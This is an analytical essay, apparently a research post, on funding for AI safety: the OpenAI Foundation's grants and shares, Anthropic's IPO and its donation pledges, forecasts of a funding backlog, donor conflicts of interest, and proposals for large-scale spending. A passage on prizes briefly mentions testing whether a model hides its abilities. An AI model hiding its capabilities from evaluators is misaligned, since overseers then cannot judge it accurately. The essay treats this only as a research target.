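The figures for the People-First fund, which supports local services, arts groups and journalism, come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). The $250 million figure is less certain because it comes from Mentat, a little-known website. Without the $40.5 million from 2025, the amounts add up to about $540 million. The OpenAI Foundation's home page lists later projects on public health data, forecasts for small farmers and voice technology, which presumably account for some of the other $460 million.

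The foundation has not said how much it spends on AI safety research outside the labs. Its resilience grants are the most likely to include such funding. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of these grants and would share the details soon. In late September 2026, his essay was still the latest item under AI Resilience on the foundation's home page. None of the ten posts at the top of its news page that autumn announced grants for AI safety research.

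If Zaremba's four areas received equal shares of the $130 million, AI model safety would get about $33 million. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, nearly twice the amount announced for all four areas combined. Manifund may be right if the foundation has since approved much more, or if Manifund counts biosecurity and cybersecurity as safety. If the real figure is $33 million, its 2026 total for the whole field falls from $1.85 billion to about $1.63 billion.

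### What "AI resilience" covers

Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added protections such as hydrants, building codes and independent testing bodies. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now consider alignment only part of the problem.

The programme starts with four areas:

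- Bio-resilience covers defences that work against many kinds of pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- Cyber-resilience mainly helps important institutions that cannot afford the defences large companies buy.
- AI model safety covers independent testing, industry standards and research on how to understand, align and control models.
- The fourth area studies how AI affects young people.

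Only model safety closely matches the work of METR and Redwood, and news coverage can easily make its funding seem far larger than it will be. Zaremba writes in a footnote that the $25 billion is split between resilience and life sciences, but *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) describes the full sum as an "AI resilience" bet.

The foundation's billion is also poor evidence of how much AI safety research can absorb, because the foundation funds so many other kinds of work. Biosecurity grants can buy equipment, and the People-First fund can choose among thousands of existing charities. If the staff find too few good model-safety projects, they can still reach their target by giving more to health or jobs.

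### One founding grantmaker

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced several senior appointments. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to lead its life sciences work, and Anna Makanju, previously an OpenAI vice president, took charge of its work with charities. The foundation also hired a finance chief and a director of operations, but was still looking for an executive director. In August it described its team as "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including one to build its systems for making grants.

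One of the August advertisements was for the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, who would be the "founding grantmaker" for that area. So Zaremba's team had been preparing resilience grants before the model-safety programme had a dedicated grantmaker. The officer would investigate possible grants, recommend them to the board, and look for founders to start organisations the field lacked. The foundation asked for at least three years' experience in AI safety and offered $220,000 to $300,000.

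Few people fit that description. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full-time, so the foundation may well have to recruit from other funders, as it did with Trefethen. If it hires an experienced grantmaker away from Coefficient, the field gains a second source of money but no extra capacity to assess projects.

The advertisement also mentions a team, led by Lennart Heim, that supplies grantees with "AI resources". The recruit would help safety groups use them productively.

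AI safety organisations cannot apply directly to the foundation for a grant. Manifund lists no application route, and the foundation's home page invites people to join an email list for news of grant opportunities. Community charities have been able to apply through the People-First rounds. The first drew about 3,000 applications for its 208 grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and the second opened on June 15, 2026. The foundation can therefore run a large public call, but it has not yet used one to find out how many AI safety projects are ready for funding.

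A funder short of staff can also give money to another institution and let it choose the projects. OpenAI did this when it contributed to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that Britain's AI Security Institute already had a grantmaking process running and many expert-reviewed proposals. The foundation could give much larger sums this way, but only as fast as the institute could find good projects.

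### Why the stake is not a budget

The foundation needs cash to make grants, which it can get by selling OpenAI shares, borrowing against them, or receiving money from OpenAI or another donor. It had only $14 million at the start of 2025, so it must have used at least one of these methods to pay its recent grants. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon, since it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

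The foundation would find it harder to sell its shares than an ordinary investor would. Private companies usually restrict who may buy their shares. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that in December 2026 OpenAI was raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the foundation tried to sell $10 billion of shares at the same time, it would compete with the company for the same investors and could lower the price for both.

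The foundation also controls OpenAI. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can stop the release of new models, as *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* explains. A large sale of shares by the controlling owner could make investors suspect that something was wrong. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, insider-trading rules would also make selling harder, because the committee might know before other investors that the company would hold back an important model. Selling shares would not necessarily end the foundation's control, because a 26 per cent stake cannot be the only source of that control.

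The foundation also has a financial reason to keep its shares. Its original stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so shares sold for $1 million then would have been worth about $2.5 million at the December 2026 valuation. A donor who cares only about the eventual size of its gifts might wait. But later grants cannot pay for research needed before dangerous systems arrive, and the share price may fall. OpenAI had earlier hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The reduction to $1.25 trillion lowered the prospective value of a 26 per cent stake by $39 billion, more than the foundation's entire $25 billion pledge.

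### What different payout rates would yield

American private foundations generally have to give away about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year, as JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) notes. The OpenAI Foundation has no such minimum because it is legally a different kind of charity. Its 2024 tax return uses a form for organisations other than private foundations.

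The table applies several payout rates to the $167 billion in the latest filing. Under the low assumption, model safety receives a quarter of the $130 million that goes to AI Resilience from each $1 billion, or 3.25 per cent of all grants. Under the high assumption, it receives 25 per cent, based on Manifund's forecast of $250 million out of $1 billion.

| Payout rate | All grants a year | Safety, low assumption | Safety, high assumption |
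|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $1.0bn | $33m | $250m |
| 1% | $1.7bn | $54m | $418m |
| 3% | $5.0bn | $163m | $1.25bn |
| 5% | $8.4bn | $271m | $2.1bn |

The foundation now gives at close to the rate in the first row. At that rate it would take 25 years to reach the $25 billion, even if every grant counted towards it. At 5 per cent it would take about three years. The December 2026 valuation would nearly double every amount in the table, provided new investors had not reduced the foundation's share of the company.

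Under the high assumption, a 5 per cent payout would give AI safety more money each year than Manifund expects all funders together to give in 2026. The foundation would struggle to assess so many grants. A Coefficient team leader expected a recruit to direct $30 million to $100 million in the first year. At that rate, the foundation would need 21 to 70 people to give away $2.1 billion, possibly more than the total number of full-time AI safety grantmakers in the world.

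### Slow, conflicted or both

The foundation's 2025 grants equalled about 0.025 per cent of its assets at the end of that year. Even the $1 billion it has promised is far below the 5 per cent that the law would require of a private foundation. But most of those assets arrived only in October 2025, and its grantmaking has grown very fast since then. The slow pace is harder to excuse in model safety, where the programme was still looking for its first dedicated grantmaker five months after the $1 billion promise, although OpenAI's staff must know many people who could have advised on early grants.

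Other critics doubt that the foundation can act independently of the company. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asks whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the Chronicle of Philanthropy article that quotes him, also reports that OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over its restructuring, which could make other charities wary of criticising OpenAI and of seeking its foundation's money.

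The foundation replies that it is a separate nonprofit that "operates independently". It lets People-First grantees choose any company's AI tools or none. Zaremba also says safety work inside AI companies is insufficient and that independent institutions should evaluate models.

Legal separation does not resolve the critics' main objection, because the same people help run both organisations. Taylor chairs both boards, and other foundation directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had advised the US government on AI safety and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. His appointment gives the foundation more expertise in judging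 safety research, but because he used to work at OpenAI, it does less to make the foundation independent of the company.

The conflict would be most serious in grants for independent testing. The foundation's safety committee oversees OpenAI's risk decisions, so a grantee that found a dangerous fault in an OpenAI model might also be criticising the people who approve its funding. This is a practical concern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over safety, citing 80 incidents, and describes the company's agreements to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems. The foundation could not easily fund METR's part of this work, however, because METR's funding rules appear to exclude the foundation's money.

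Publishing the resilience grants would let outsiders check part of the foundation's claim to independence. They could see whether it supports groups that criticise OpenAI, and whether it renews a grant after an embarrassing finding.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity matters as much as the financial side. On that view, the foundation might do more for safety by stopping one dangerous release than by making any grant. Stopping a release could also reduce the value of the foundation's shares in OpenAI. A 10 per cent fall would cost it almost $17 billion on paper, but it would still have enough for about 150 years of grants at its present rate of giving. Critics can fairly object to that low rate, but it means the foundation could hold back a model without cutting its support for anyone.

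## Anthropic's share wealth and the forecasts of a backlog

The OpenAI Foundation has one board, whereas Anthropic's wealth belongs to seven founders, thousands of employees and the company itself, and each can decide separately what to give and when. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the offering was worth $81 billion and could value the company at around $1.5 trillion. Almost all of the money raised went to Anthropic to run its business. The listing matters to charities because it gives the founders' and employees' shares a market price and, eventually, buyers.

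### The promised shares

The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. An Associated Press report carried by KSL values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price, and the share counts support that figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the founders' holdings from the amended prospectus as 241 million to 245 million shares each, or 1.70 billion in total. Eighty per cent of those shares at $83 each is worth $113 billion. The counts include some stock options and, for chief executive Dario Amodei, shares for which he may hold only voting rights, which could explain the small difference.

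The founders' pledge is not legally binding, and its value depends on the share price. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge tripled in value in eight months, although no founder promised a larger proportion of their wealth.

Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their donations. It gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by UA.News in *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged $23 billion and that the matching shares could be worth $53 billion. Those estimates imply an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two-thirds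 of the pledged value would come from staff who qualify for the higher rate. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part. With 5,300 employees, the average participant would have pledged almost $9 million, though a few hundred early hires probably account for most of the total.

The third promise comes from Anthropic itself, which said in October 2026 that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company it owns outright. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund may give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or address AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

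| Source | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.36bn | $113bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85bn | $71bn |
| Company matching | 0.55bn | $46bn |
| Employees' pledges | about 0.24bn | about $20bn |
| Total | about 3.0bn | about $250bn |

(The employees' share count comes from dividing TechCrunch's estimate by the price of about $95 that it used.)

The promised shares total about 17 per cent of the company. Anthropic's own figure is "roughly 20%", which may be rounded up or use a different count of shares. Either way, the promised shares are about three times as many as Anthropic sold in the offering, so donors and charities would have to sell them over several years to avoid pushing the price down.

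AI safety groups outside the labs have little reason to count on the Public Benefit Fund. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study and address AI's effect on workers. Olson reports that Anthropic says its work on safety and on understanding how models function will continue inside the company. The fund can also hand out cash directly, so it could spend any amount without having to find research projects. Anthropic's founders and employees are therefore the more likely source of new money for the field.

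### Why little can move before spring 2027

Anthropic restricts when its staff can sell their shares. Mint reports that employees could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that they need a trading plan, a written agreement that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. The delay makes it harder for staff to trade on what they know about unreleased models or revenue.

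Someone with 100,000 shares could thus have sold $830,000 worth at the offer price on the first day. Another $2.9 million worth could be sold after the results, and the remaining $4.6 million only through a plan. The Associated Press reports that many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their holdings until spring 2027.

Employees may also give to donor-advised funds long before any charity receives the money. Anthropic works with companies such as Daffy that provide these accounts. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, calls them "a scandal" in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving. Reich objects that donors face no deadline for paying the money out, while the companies holding it earn fees as long as it stays in the accounts. He says wealth advisers are marketing the accounts to Anthropic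 employees who have not yet decided what to support.

Berger is less worried. He believes donor-advised funds pay out about 20 per cent of their assets a year on average, compared with 5 per cent for a typical private foundation. Reich accepts an industry average of roughly 15 to 20 per cent but points out that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts. If one donor pays out 40 per cent of a $10 million account and another pays out nothing from an account of the same size, the average is still 20 per cent. Anthropic's employees are mostly young and have demanding jobs, so they may resemble the second donor for some years. Adam Nash expects them to give faster than earlier generations, though as Daffy's chief executive he has an interest in saying so.

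Past fortunes give some support to the pessimists. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make AI donors act with more urgency. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and have too many options. He still expects Anthropic's founders to honour their pledges eventually.

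Reich thinks technology donors want to be effective, spend their fortunes within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient is one way to achieve all three, but it would send the new money to the grantmakers who already say they lack time. Berger expects such donors to defer to existing organisations on "well under 50 percent" of the money.

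### Forecasts of yearly giving

The best-known forecast comes from Ransohoff's essay of May 2026. She added up $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, including the effect of matching. She assumed that donors would want to spend 10 per cent of this $370 billion, or $37 billion, each year, because foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 per cent. For her higher figure, she assumed that both companies double in value and that fear of what AI may do raises the rate to 15 per cent. That gives $111 billion, which she rounds to "closer to" $100 billion.

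| Forecast | Assets | Spent each year | Giving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff, lower | $370bn | 10% | $37bn |
| Ransohoff, higher | $740bn | 15% | about $100bn |
| Berger | about $400bn | about 10% | about $40bn |
| Center for Global Development | not stated | not stated | $50–100bn |
| Reich's historical rate on Ransohoff's assets | $370bn | 1–1.5% | $4–6bn |

The agreement between the first and third rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Berger was commenting on Ransohoff's essay and called her inputs reasonable as orders of magnitude. But he warned that both inputs are highly uncertain, especially in the early years, and that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), which introduces a series of essays from the Center for Global Development (CGD), gives its range without a calculation.

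Reich's rate explains most of the gap between the lowest estimate and the others. He says the wealthy have given away about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, even after earlier public campaigns for generosity. His figure seems to be a share of people's wealth, whereas Ransohoff's 10 per cent applies to money already set aside for charity, so the two rates are compatible. Ransohoff's is the better guide if the founders soon move their shares into charitable accounts, and Reich's is better if they have only promised to give. Reich also allows that the forecasts could be far too low, since donors who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have little reason to save money for later.

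The listing changed two of Ransohoff's inputs. She assumed the founders owned 13 per cent of Anthropic, but their 1.70 billion shares are about 9.4 per cent of the company. The higher share price more than offset the smaller stake, so their pledge is worth $113 billion instead of her $90 billion. With the employees' pledges and matching, the comparable total for Anthropic is $179 billion instead of $150 billion. Her 10 per cent of that would be about $18 billion a year, not counting the Public Benefit Fund.

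None of these figures is a forecast of giving to AI safety alone. The philosopher Peter Singer sees the money as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and Berger notes that $40 billion a year would roughly replace the foreign aid the American government cut in 2025. Charities for wild animals are talking to the donors' advisers, and at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety and organisations linked to effective altruism will do well. Berger also expects historically large increases in their funding, but neither source estimates their share. If AI safety received 1 per cent of Ransohoff's lower figure, it would get $370 million a year, and at 5 per cent it would get $1.85 billion, the same as Manifund expects all the field's funders to give in 2026.

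### How the inflow model produces a backlog

PierreChuzeville's funnel model, published in July 2026, estimates the missing percentage and compares the result with what the field can use. It starts with $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $78.3 billion for Anthropic's founders and a cautious estimate of $10.9 billion for Anthropic's employees, then reduces these sums at each stage of the funnel. The main result includes only the foundation's and founders' money. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and invites readers to challenge its assumptions.

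In the central case, money for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the founders' and the OpenAI Foundation's holdings are assumed to become much easier to sell, and then stays level until 2035. From 2028, the founders supply $3.68 billion a year and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion. But the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, about four times its total 2025 funding in the model ($0.22 billion). It cannot use the full $6.84 billion a year until 2033. By then, about $20 billion has had to wait, arrive in stages or go into building capacity.

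These results are close to those from assuming that capacity starts at $0.22 billion in 2025 and grows by 60 per cent a year. Capacity in year *t* is then 0.22 × 1.6^(*t* − 2025) billion dollars.

| Year | Target | Capacity at 60% growth | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.90bn | $5.94bn |
| 2029 | $6.84bn | $1.44bn | $5.40bn |
| 2030 | $6.84bn | $2.31bn | $4.53bn |
| 2031 | $6.84bn | $3.69bn | $3.15bn |
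| 2032 | $6.84bn | $5.91bn | $0.93bn |
| 2033 | $6.84bn | $9.45bn | none |

The last column adds up to $19.95 billion. PierreChuzeville's growth rates must differ somewhat, because the model's 2035 capacity of $14.86 billion is lower than this rule gives. The rule still matches the backlog and the year capacity catches up, so it can show how much the result depends on each assumption.

Catching up in 2033 would stop the backlog from growing but would not clear it. In the model, capacity in 2035 exceeds that year's new money by about $8 billion. Even at that pace, the field would need two and a half years to spend the accumulated $20 billion.

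### Changing the baseline and the growth rate

The baseline of $0.22 billion looks too low. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $351 million in 2025, and Manifund's list adds up to $570 million. The model covers "strict AI safety", and a narrow enough definition of that could justify the lower number, since Coefficient's technical safety grants came to only $157 million. But the same definition would then have to apply to the new donors' money, which would lower the $6.84 billion too.

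In the next table, the target stays at $6.84 billion a year from 2028 and the other two inputs vary. Each cell shows the total backlog and the year in which capacity reaches the target.

| Yearly growth | $0.22bn in 2025 | $0.351bn in 2025 | $0.57bn in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $76bn, 2044 | $60bn, 2042 | $44bn, 2039 |
| 40% | $34bn, 2036 | $25bn, 2034 | $17bn, 2033 |
| 60% | $20bn, 2033 | $14bn, 2032 | $8bn, 2031 |

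Using Manifund's total instead of the model's baseline cuts the backlog by more than half at 60 per cent growth. Lowering growth from 60 to 20 per cent nearly quadruples the backlog. The growth rate therefore matters more than the baseline, and is harder to know. Technical staff have grown by 21 per cent a year, and Ryan Kidd of MATS put the whole field's growth at about 25 per cent. Growth of 60 per cent a year for seven years would multiply spending 27-fold. If spending per person stayed the same, the number of people working outside the labs and government would rise from 860 to about 23,000.

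Grantmakers have recently moved much faster than that. Manifund expects funders to give $1.85 billion in 2026, twice the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028. If the field could usefully spend all of that in one year, capacity would reach $6.84 billion by 2032 even at 25 per cent growth, with a backlog of about $11 billion. But many of the 2026 grants cover several years. If only half of the total pays for one year's work, capacity at the same growth rate reaches that level in 2035, and the backlog is $26 billion. Nobody can tell which starting point is closer to the truth until the recipients of the large 2026 grants have spent them.

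The model also leaves existing donors out of its yearly target. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and organisations that fill their vacancies with that money will not need an Anthropic founder to fund the same posts. If the field could use only $0.92 billion in 2028, Coefficient might supply all of it, leaving even less room for new money than the model shows.

The target is at least as doubtful as the capacity estimate. The founders' $3.68 billion is 4.7 per cent of their $78.3 billion, so if they paid out 10 per cent of their charitable money each year, nearly half of that payout would have to go to AI safety. The foundation's $3.17 billion is about 13 times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety in 2026, and Manifund's figure may be much too high.

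Suppose instead that the founders pay out 10 per cent of their $113 billion each year and give a tenth of that to AI safety, while the foundation stays at $250 million. The new money would be about $1.4 billion a year. Even with the model's low baseline and 60 per cent growth, the backlog would be about $0.5 billion in 2028 and would stop growing in 2029. A donor could therefore remove almost the whole backlog by changing only the share that goes to safety, without learning anything new about the field.

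If donors read a forecast of a backlog and hold back until 2033, the growth in capacity that the forecast assumes may not happen, because capacity does not grow by itself while money goes unspent.

### Two share prices

The forecasts depend mainly on the value of two companies in the same industry. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by almost $1.4 billion. If the shares fell by half from the offer price, the pledge would be worth about $56 billion. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts in shares, so the match would lose value along with the gifts. PierreChuzeville describes the model's two sources as correlated, and a general loss of confidence in AI would probably reduce both.

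The Public Benefit Fund magnifies this dependence when prices rise. The board can grant it another 2 per cent of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half, and UA.News puts the next threshold at $124.50 a share. If the share price rose by half, from $83 to $124.50, and the fund's stake grew from 5 to 7 per cent, the fund's value would about double.

A fall in Anthropic's shares would still do less damage than the collapse of FTX did, because Anthropic sells a real product. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and has written about the expected donations, also told Transformer that grants paid from legitimately earned shares could not be clawed back. Charities would lose future income but keep what they had received.

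Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares early. Suppose an account holds $100 million of Anthropic shares and plans to give $20 million a year for five years. If it sells everything at once and holds cash, it can pay all five grants whatever happens to the company. If it sells only as each grant falls due and the price halves after the first year, it has $40 million left to cover $80 million of planned grants. Selling early gives up any later gains, which employees who believe that the market undervalues Anthropic will find hard. But for a safety organisation that hires people on a promise of three years' funding, being sure of the third year's money matters more than a chance of receiving twice as much.

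### Will these donors fund their company's critics?

Many people in AI safety worry that donors who own Anthropic shares will avoid groups that could harm the company. Transformer quoted a commenter who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thinks PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much. It expects more money to go to alignment research, moderate governance proposals, and tests that Anthropic uses in its safety policy.

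The founders would keep a large financial interest in Anthropic even after honouring their pledge in full. The remaining 20 per cent of their shares was worth about $28 billion at the offer price, or $4 billion each. A founder with no interest in personal wealth would face a similar conflict of interest, because the shares also pay for the giving. If a campaign for stricter rules took 1 per cent off Anthropic's value, the pledged shares would lose more than $1 billion. A founder who wanted to save as many lives as possible might count that loss as a cost of funding the campaign.

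Shared beliefs could have the same effect without any self-interest. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy and has argued for getting companies to take more risk-reducing measures that "don't slow them down". People who join Anthropic tend to believe that a careful company should build powerful AI, so they could judge every proposal honestly and still see little value in one that aims to stop such a company from building it.

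The conflict of interest is sharpest for groups that check Anthropic's claims. The company's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits most likely to do these reviews. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on gifts from lab employees, while Epoch AI accepted money from the labs themselves.

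Anthropic's political spending is some evidence against the prediction. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and Transformer counted $401,250 in employee donations to the campaigns of four such candidates. People at Anthropic will therefore fund efforts to regulate their own industry, but they might not support a group that wants Anthropic in particular to stop training models. Some regulation might also hurt Anthropic less than it hurts less careful rivals.

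Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if the donors used their money to improve their own industry, since they know it best. An Anthropic engineer may well recognise a useless safety test faster than a professional grantmaker. Wenar also thinks that accountability has to cover the whole industry, because competition makes it hard for any one company to restrain itself.

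Biased donors could help the groups they avoid. If Anthropic's employees paid for $300 million of alignment research that Coefficient now supports, Coefficient could move the $300 million it frees up to work that those employees would not fund. But Coefficient would have to want to, and its main donors also exclude some work. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Whatever Coefficient's reasons, she would need a donor who has no stake in Anthropic and does not follow Coefficient's advice. Neither the listing nor the matching programme creates many such donors.

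## Proposals for spending a billion dollars or more a year

If a few per cent of the giving that forecasters expect from OpenAI and Anthropic wealth goes to AI safety, donors will have to find uses for more than $1 billion a year in new money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, some of it as investments. Salaries could not quickly absorb even $1 billion a year. At $600,000 per person, including computing and other costs, that would employ about 1,670 people, almost twice as many as now work on AI safety outside the labs and government. A proposal on this scale has to attract many people from elsewhere or spend the money on something other than staff.

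### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, its first public call for founders of AI safety organisations, in September 2026. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* argues that, until recently, AI had nothing like aviation's incident investigators or finance's independent auditors. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose | Length |
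|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2m | test an idea and form a team | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2m–$20m | launch and expand an organisation | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20m to $200m or more | back an exceptional new team or expand a proven one | not stated |

Coefficient also wants founders from outside AI safety, such as people who have built security-critical systems, audited organisations, run companies or shown that they can spot talent. Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, and can apply for the next stage after three months if the work is going well. Coefficient will consider a company only if it is a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. It also invites people to propose new teams inside existing organisations, which would spare them from building a management team from scratch.

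According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project devoted to them. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and software to protect AI development from theft.

Coefficient has not announced a total budget for Tailwind. Five grants of $200 million would add up to a billion dollars, but Coefficient would need to find five teams that could justify them. If it gave 60 founders $1 million each, then gave 20 of them $10 million each, and then gave five of those $100 million each, it would commit $760 million, two-thirds of it in the last five grants. To commit $1 billion a year at these rates, it would need almost 80 new founders every year.

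The response to the call will not show how many such people exist. Coefficient Giving expects many of its best leads to come from talent scouts, referral rewards and events, and it may close the public form if too many people use it (*We want the world's top talent at the helm*).

Coefficient Giving is running a parallel call in global health that puts more emphasis on the shortage of grantmakers. It offers new funds as much as $50 million, and possibly more, and judges them partly on whether they could attract and spend another $100 million from other donors. Tailwind mainly seeks organisations that do the work themselves. AI safety has perhaps 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers, so a few new funds might increase the field's capacity more than the same number of research groups would.

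### Institutes and focused research organisations

Redwood's latest grant from Coefficient Giving covers two years, so it provides at least $35 million a year. A billion dollars a year would support about 28 organisations of that size, and donors would have to find leaders for nearly all of them. How much the field gains depends partly on who those leaders are, because a safety researcher who starts an institute will probably begin by hiring from other safety groups, while a famous mathematician can hire people who would never have applied to a safety organisation.

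One proposal is to match the labs' pay for senior researchers, most of whom earn $500,000 to $1 million a year by its author's estimate. Hiring a thousand people at those rates would cost up to $1 billion a year. The people already in the field would want raises too. If the 860 outside the labs and government earned $300,000 on average, raising them all to $1 million would cost another $600 million a year without adding anyone. The labs could also respond by raising their own offers.

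A focused research organisation avoids part of this competition. It is a temporary nonprofit team that builds one tool, dataset or technology too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. An engineer who knows how to build secure hardware could join one without first learning alignment theory. If each organisation cost $50 million over five years, $1 billion a year would support 100 at once.

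This model is limited by the number of problems that someone can specify well enough to build a solution. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is looking for such problems. It asks contributors to describe a concrete project and how to carry it out, and it accepts several pitches from one person. The pitches could give donors a stock of plans, but each plan would still need a founder. The model also works poorly for open-ended subjects such as agent foundations, because nobody can say in advance what the finished product would be.

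### Computing for outside researchers

Computing could absorb a billion dollars a year with hardly any new staff. Renting one advanced AI chip all year costs about $26,000, assuming a price of $3 an hour, so a billion dollars would rent about 38,000 chips, or 44 for every person now working on AI safety outside the labs and government. A university consortium, a government or a new nonprofit could run a shared cluster, and donors could later cut the rental budget without laying off researchers.

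Existing offers are much smaller. In August 2026, Thinking Machines began giving researchers up to $50,000 in credits to study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It suggests studying, among other topics, whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems more than its ability to attack them. A billion dollars would pay for 20,000 grants of the maximum size. The credits work only on Tinker, the company's own service, so they probably cost it less than their face value.

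Donors could easily buy more computing than outside researchers can use. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it said the labs were uniquely placed to do research requiring advanced models and large-scale computing, according to Business Today. OpenAI has an interest in that view, but a researcher with thousands of chips still couldn't study a lab's unreleased model. Anyone running a large cluster would also have to reject projects that mainly made AI more capable.

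### Prizes and advance commitments

Some people have suggested billion-dollar prizes for solving the central technical problems in AI safety. A prize lets a funder pay for a result without choosing in advance who will produce it. A funder could also make an advance commitment, which is a promise to buy something that does not yet exist. For example, it could promise $20 million for the first reliable test of whether a model is hiding its abilities.

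Prizes save grantmakers' time at the start but need a clear rule for deciding who has won. A jury can check whether a tool finds faults that researchers planted in a model. Checking whether a system more capable than the jurors will remain safe in untested situations would be much harder, and a dependable way to do that would already solve much of the problem.

Researchers also need salaries while they compete for a prize. If ten teams have an equal chance of winning $100 million, each can expect $10 million on average, but nine will receive nothing, and few nonprofits could get a loan on those odds. The labs can afford the risk, so a prize meant to support outside research might go to a lab for work it would have done anyway. If no one wins, the prize money funds no research.

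Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post* recommends a less formal way of paying for results, in which funders give people who have done exceptional work more money and freedom than their next project alone seems to justify. This approach needs no precise rule and rewards groups that took risks, but it does not help people who cannot afford to start.

### Help for public evaluators

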